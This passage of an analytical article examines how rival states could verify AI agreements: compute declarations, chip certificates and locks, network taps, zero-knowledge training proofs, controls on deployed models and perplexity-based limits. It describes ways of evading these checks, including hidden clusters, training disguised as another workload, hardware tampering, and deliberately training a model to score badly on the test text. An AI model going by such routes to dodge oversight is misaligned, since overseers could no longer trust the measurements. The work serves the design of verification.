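| Who can check it? | The company, and authorities that obtain the log | Anyone with the receipts and the public keys |
| Can an action be missing? | Yes | Yes, if the agent can bypass the gate |

Receipts could also reveal less than an ordinary log, because they contain a hash of the payment instead of its details. The standard form should include a secret random number in the hash, as with any commitment to data that outsiders could guess. The company would reveal that number and the payment details only to an auditor or a court.

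An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. Article 12 would then not require its owner to keep any log, so receipts would depend on what the company, its bank or its insurer required.

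## Verifying an agreement between states on AI development

A company can put a gate on its own agents because it owns the accounts they spend from, but two rival governments have no common owner who could install a gate for both. If they agree not to train any model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations unless it first passes an agreed safety test, each will want evidence that the other is complying. But neither will give foreign inspectors free access to its data centres, where they could steal models or military secrets, and neither trusts the other's chips or software.

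Verification between states must guard against a stronger adversary than in the commercial cases. A government can order its chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers to cheat together, whereas an iPhone user can hope that Apple and its suppliers won't all conspire. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out how states might check an agreement under those conditions. It considers only projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months, because policing smaller ones would intrude much further on ordinary computing.

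### Declared and undeclared computing

Under their plan, each state confidentially declares its large computing clusters and what it used them for, including the models, data and code. The other state then has four things to verify:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared models, data and code obey the agreement.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

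If all four are true, the state can't have broken the agreement on a large scale. But a state that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation with each of the first three checks but a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the state will build a hidden cluster, and the whole system will be only about 30% effective, even if proofs about declared training runs improve.

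The declarations contain some of a country's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose examining them in a "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the computers inside. The state under inspection controls the room around them, supervises the operators and limits how much information can leave. The verifier might learn only whether the state complied with each rule.

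### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle check all four points. If one layer failed, the others might still catch a violation.

| Layer | What it checks | What the verifier must trust | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | The chips' design, manufacture and resistance to tampering | Basic features exist, but probably not secure enough |
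| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | The taps, and that no important traffic bypasses them | Nobody has a complete method for analysing the traffic |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the chips did more work than declared | The sensors, and the computers that repeat samples of the work | Suitable for existing chips, but key methods are missing |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about any violation | That someone involved will report it | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
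| Staff interviews | Whether people's accounts are consistent | That the people involved can't all lie convincingly | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | The agency's sources and its honesty with other states | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

Engineers can add some types of network taps and sensors to chips already in use, but both states would first need to be confident that the devices don't spy on or sabotage the data centre. They could agree on one simple, open design, take apart a random sample of the devices and restrict what the devices can transmit.

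The best place for a tap is between individual chips, but those connections carry about a terabyte per second and often use proprietary hardware. Taps between servers are easier to build but capture less data. Those connections still carry about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so a tap would have to process the data immediately or keep only a sample.

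Sensors may be too imprecise to reveal a hidden project. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, and the verifier can estimate their total work to within 5%. The margin of error then equals the work of 5,000 chips running the whole time. A state could use that margin to hide a project that Baker and colleagues would count as large-scale.

The layers that rely on people need much less new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each person involved in a secret project of that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be

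$$1 - 0.99^{287} \approx 94\%$$

With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be only 18%. People who work under the same threats don't decide independently, so the real figures could be much lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may let projects run with fewer staff, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

To find hidden clusters, the verifier could track AI chips from the factory until their destruction and inspect random samples of them. This would be harder for the millions of chips already sold. Satellite images can help find data centres, but a state could build one underground or spread it over many small sites.

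### Chips that certify their own work

A workload certificate is a statement, signed by a chip, of which code and data produced a model. In outline, the certificate for job $i$ is

$$C_i = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\text{code}),\ H(\text{data}),\ H(\text{starting weights}),\ H(\text{final weights}),\ i\big)$$

The verifier can compare these hashes with the declared files inside a trusted cluster. The number $i$ lets the verifier detect missing certificates. If the chip's protected counter is at 412 and the state hands over only 411 certificates, the state has withheld one.

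Such certificates would give the most direct view of a cluster's work, without inferring it from power use or traffic. Baker and colleagues mention a limited version that is already open source. A full version would need secure boot, which makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software would have to stay in place the whole time the chip is running.

The system software would also have to recognise disguised training. An operator might make a cluster appear to run a weather simulation while it trains a model, and hide the model's weights in the simulation's output. The software would therefore have to examine the computation itself, and nobody has a reliable way to do this when the programmer is trying to disguise it.

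The hardware is another weak point. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. A state that wants to cheat also has physical access to its chips, and researchers have shown that this can be enough to defeat current protections. Some flaws are built into the silicon and can be fixed only by replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

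### Chips that refuse unapproved work

A compliance-locked chip also blocks work that breaks the agreement. One version regularly needs a new licence, a signed message from the verifier confirming that the chip's certificates are in order. Without it, the chip slows down or stops.

The strongest argument for locks is that they also work on clusters nobody has found. A state could hide 50,000 locked chips, but without licences they would soon be useless for a forbidden training run. The verifier would still need to find older chips without locks and any factory making new chips without them.

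However, a hidden chip needs stronger protection than a declared one. Certificates from declared clusters can be useful even if the chips are only tamper-evident, because inspectors can check a random sample for damage. Inspectors won't see hidden chips, so the locks on those chips have to withstand attacks by a government's engineers for years. Baker and colleagues say that tamper-proofing at this level still faces major technical challenges.

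The other objection is political. Whoever controls the licences can shut down another country's AI chips, including those doing work the agreement allows. A government might use this power in an unrelated dispute, and anyone who stole the signing key could use it for blackmail.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but the effect depends on which signatures a licence needs. If a signature from either state is enough, a cheating state can license itself. If both states must sign, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing. The agreement could add a third party and require any two of the three signatures, but the third party would then decide every dispute between the states.

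A less drastic option is for each state to license its own chips through a small set of machines that the other state monitors. The monitoring state would learn about every licence but couldn't veto any. This removes most of the danger of abuse, but it also means the lock can't be used to stop a violation. It is probably the more realistic option for rivals that expect disputes.

### Proving a training run without special chips

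In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, a group in Paris, proposed replacing much of this trust in chips with mathematics in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy, and think a proof of concept for their own method could be ready in about three years.

1. **Commit to the plan.** Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset, the initial weights $w_0$ and any promised limits:

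$$h = H\big(H(\text{procedure}) \,\|\, R(w_0) \,\|\, R(\text{dataset}) \,\|\, H(\text{limits})\big)$$

Here $R$ is the root of a Merkle tree. The procedure itself stays secret.

2. **Record the run.** At every training step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer of the model. Network taps separately hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent a run that never happened.
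3. **Answer challenges.** An auditor picks steps and values at random. The developer reloads the stored weights and repeats that part of the run.
4. **Prove the answers.** A zero-knowledge proof shows that the repeated values match the earlier hashes and follow from the committed procedure.

Unlike FlashProve, this design checks the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed. The fast random test for matrix products doesn't work here, because rounding can make its two sides differ even when the GPU made no mistake. The auditor instead checks random entries of each matrix it examines. With the proposed 4,605 samples, the chance of missing every wrong entry is about $10^{-20}$ when 1% of the entries are wrong, but it rises to about 1% when 0.1% are wrong and to 63% when 0.01% are wrong. The auditor also examines only some of the steps. The suggested audit makes 10,610 challenges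 in a run of 100,000 steps, so if the auditor chose steps at random, it would have about a 10% chance of examining any particular one.

The method is better suited to catching a developer who exceeds a limit on total computing power. Each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total $F$, and it is valid only if

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + F_{\text{step}} \le F_{\max}$$

A developer who secretly trained on twice the declared amount of data would use undeclared data in half the steps. Seven random checks of the data would catch this with probability $1 - 2^{-7}$, or about 99%. The taps would reveal extra steps, because each step requires a new round of communication between machines.

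#### The overhead target

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim to keep the extra cost of training to single-digit percentages, and estimate it at 2% to 10%, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, so that the developer can repeat a step and get exactly the same bits. They measured a slowdown of 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s.

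The estimate also assumes that faster software will reduce the slowdown from hashing to between 0.5% and 1.5%. The current version causes a slowdown of 1.6% to 3.3%, which could bring the total for the longer texts to 11.5%, slightly over the target. Splitting each layer's calculations across several GPUs, a common technique in large training runs, may add more until someone writes a new program for exchanging the results.

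The proofs cost less than the slowdown. Proving one full step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost roughly $14,000. The suggested audit proves only ten full steps and otherwise makes cheaper challenges, so the total would be about $326,000.

All the figures for the larger model are estimates. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that tells a model how to adjust its weights, for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The first goal is a proof for a model with just a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of the plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. They list 12 other open problems.

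The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, all of which are increasingly common in frontier AI. Hardware faults are also a problem because a training run of ten million GPU-hours might contain between 100 and 1,000 accidental errors, and a cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as more of these errors.

The claim of "is possible" in the title is therefore a well-argued forecast. Even a finished system would cover only declared runs, so the states would need another way to look for hidden clusters.

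### When the model is already trained

A limit on training also does not cover what a state does with a model afterwards. The state can make the same model more capable by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers or connecting it to tools. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that these methods might give a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations abilities that would otherwise take $10^{26}$. Such a model could stay far below the limit in the example.

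Ansari's paper, dated September 10, rates 20 ways to govern AI while it is in use. Six monitor what a service does, seven verify claims about it and seven restrict it. Ansari looked for each in the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less depth, Amazon's Bedrock. When sources disagreed about how ready a method was, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
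|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying customers, filtering answers, suspending access |
| Near-term, about 2–3 years | 2 | Attested inference in a TEE |
| Requires R&D, about 5–10 years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference, a hardware-signed certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and agreed on five. On the other two, the second rater was more cautious by one point. That is reasonable agreement, but the sample is very small.

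The vendors often meet the same need in different ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Vertex AI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shown to customers | Full text, a summary or only a signature | Summaries | Full text in its console, only a signature through the API | Depends on the model's developer |
| Signed reasoning or tool calls | Yes | No | Yes | No signature of its own on each call |
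| Filtering of answers | Anthropic applies its own rules | Free tool that customers can call | Customers set thresholds | Paid, configurable filter |
| Attested inference through the model API | Not documented | Not documented | No | No |

"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider already sells the basic technology, not that the technology would convince a suspicious government. Token counts, for example, come from the provider's own records.

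Ansari therefore also asked how well each measure would work against 12 kinds of adversary, from a casual user to a state that runs the service itself. Thirteen of the 20 measures were adequate against users with few resources. In an agreement between rival states, however, the party under inspection is a state-level operator. No measure was adequate against that adversary, and only three were partly effective: attested inference, signed tool calls and rate limits.

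#### Ratings that later work has changed

Later releases weaken the case for two of these ratings. Ansari put zero-knowledge proofs of inference five to ten years away, noting that researchers had demonstrated them only on small models. Less than two months later, FlashProve proved outputs from a 400-billion-parameter model. "Near-term" now seems a fairer rating for short texts and open-weight mixture-of-experts models. Ansari's objection that proofs cost too much for ordinary commercial use still holds.

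Attested inference has also advanced. Cohere, which wasn't among the four vendors, launched its attested service six days after the date on Ansari's paper. The launch supports reclassifying the basic technology as "currently deployable", even though the four vendors' model APIs didn't offer it when Ansari checked.

Neither release changes the result for states. A government that secretly runs a forbidden model won't attach proofs to its answers.

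### The right proof of the wrong number

A fixed limit on computing power gets weaker as training methods improve. According to Ansari, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the agreed limit could produce a model that would have needed about 27 times as much computation when the states signed. This is a reason to limit ability directly.

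On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that would apply to companies rather than states. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and that the first limit would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

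They suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. The usual calculation takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to each of the $N$ actual tokens and averages the logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A lower log-perplexity, $L$, means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy for models, while perplexity has remained informative for years and may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

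States could verify such a score with great confidence. They could commit to the model and the test text, then run the calculation in a trusted cluster and sign the result, or eventually prove the result in zero knowledge. But they would have to agree on how to count tokens. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a file, and for both the negative logarithms add up to 200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, their scores are $200/250 = 0.8$ and $200/200 = 1.0$. A rule against scores below 0.9 would stop the first model and allow the second.

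Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem. Choosing the test text is harder. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes OpenAI's test text as a snapshot of the company's own code, which rivals can't use and which favours models trained on similar material. A developer could try to stay within a limit by leaving such material out of the training data, or by deliberately training the model to do badly on it. Microsoft's AI chief said different labs' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

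Perplexity also leaves out much of what happens after a model's initial training. Pachocki acknowledges, in a passage quoted by Mint's *Explained*, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all of that progress.

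A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can add abilities without lowering perplexity. Progress would then come from a stage of training that the limit doesn't measure and the proposed training proofs don't yet cover.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Pachocki hasn't proposed a specific first limit. A combination of measures would be harder to evade than any one of them. But Baker and colleagues expect that states would have to review technical limits regularly as they learn more about the risks. Both sides of a treaty would have to accept each change, and a state whose models were strong in ways the old test missed would have good reason to refuse.
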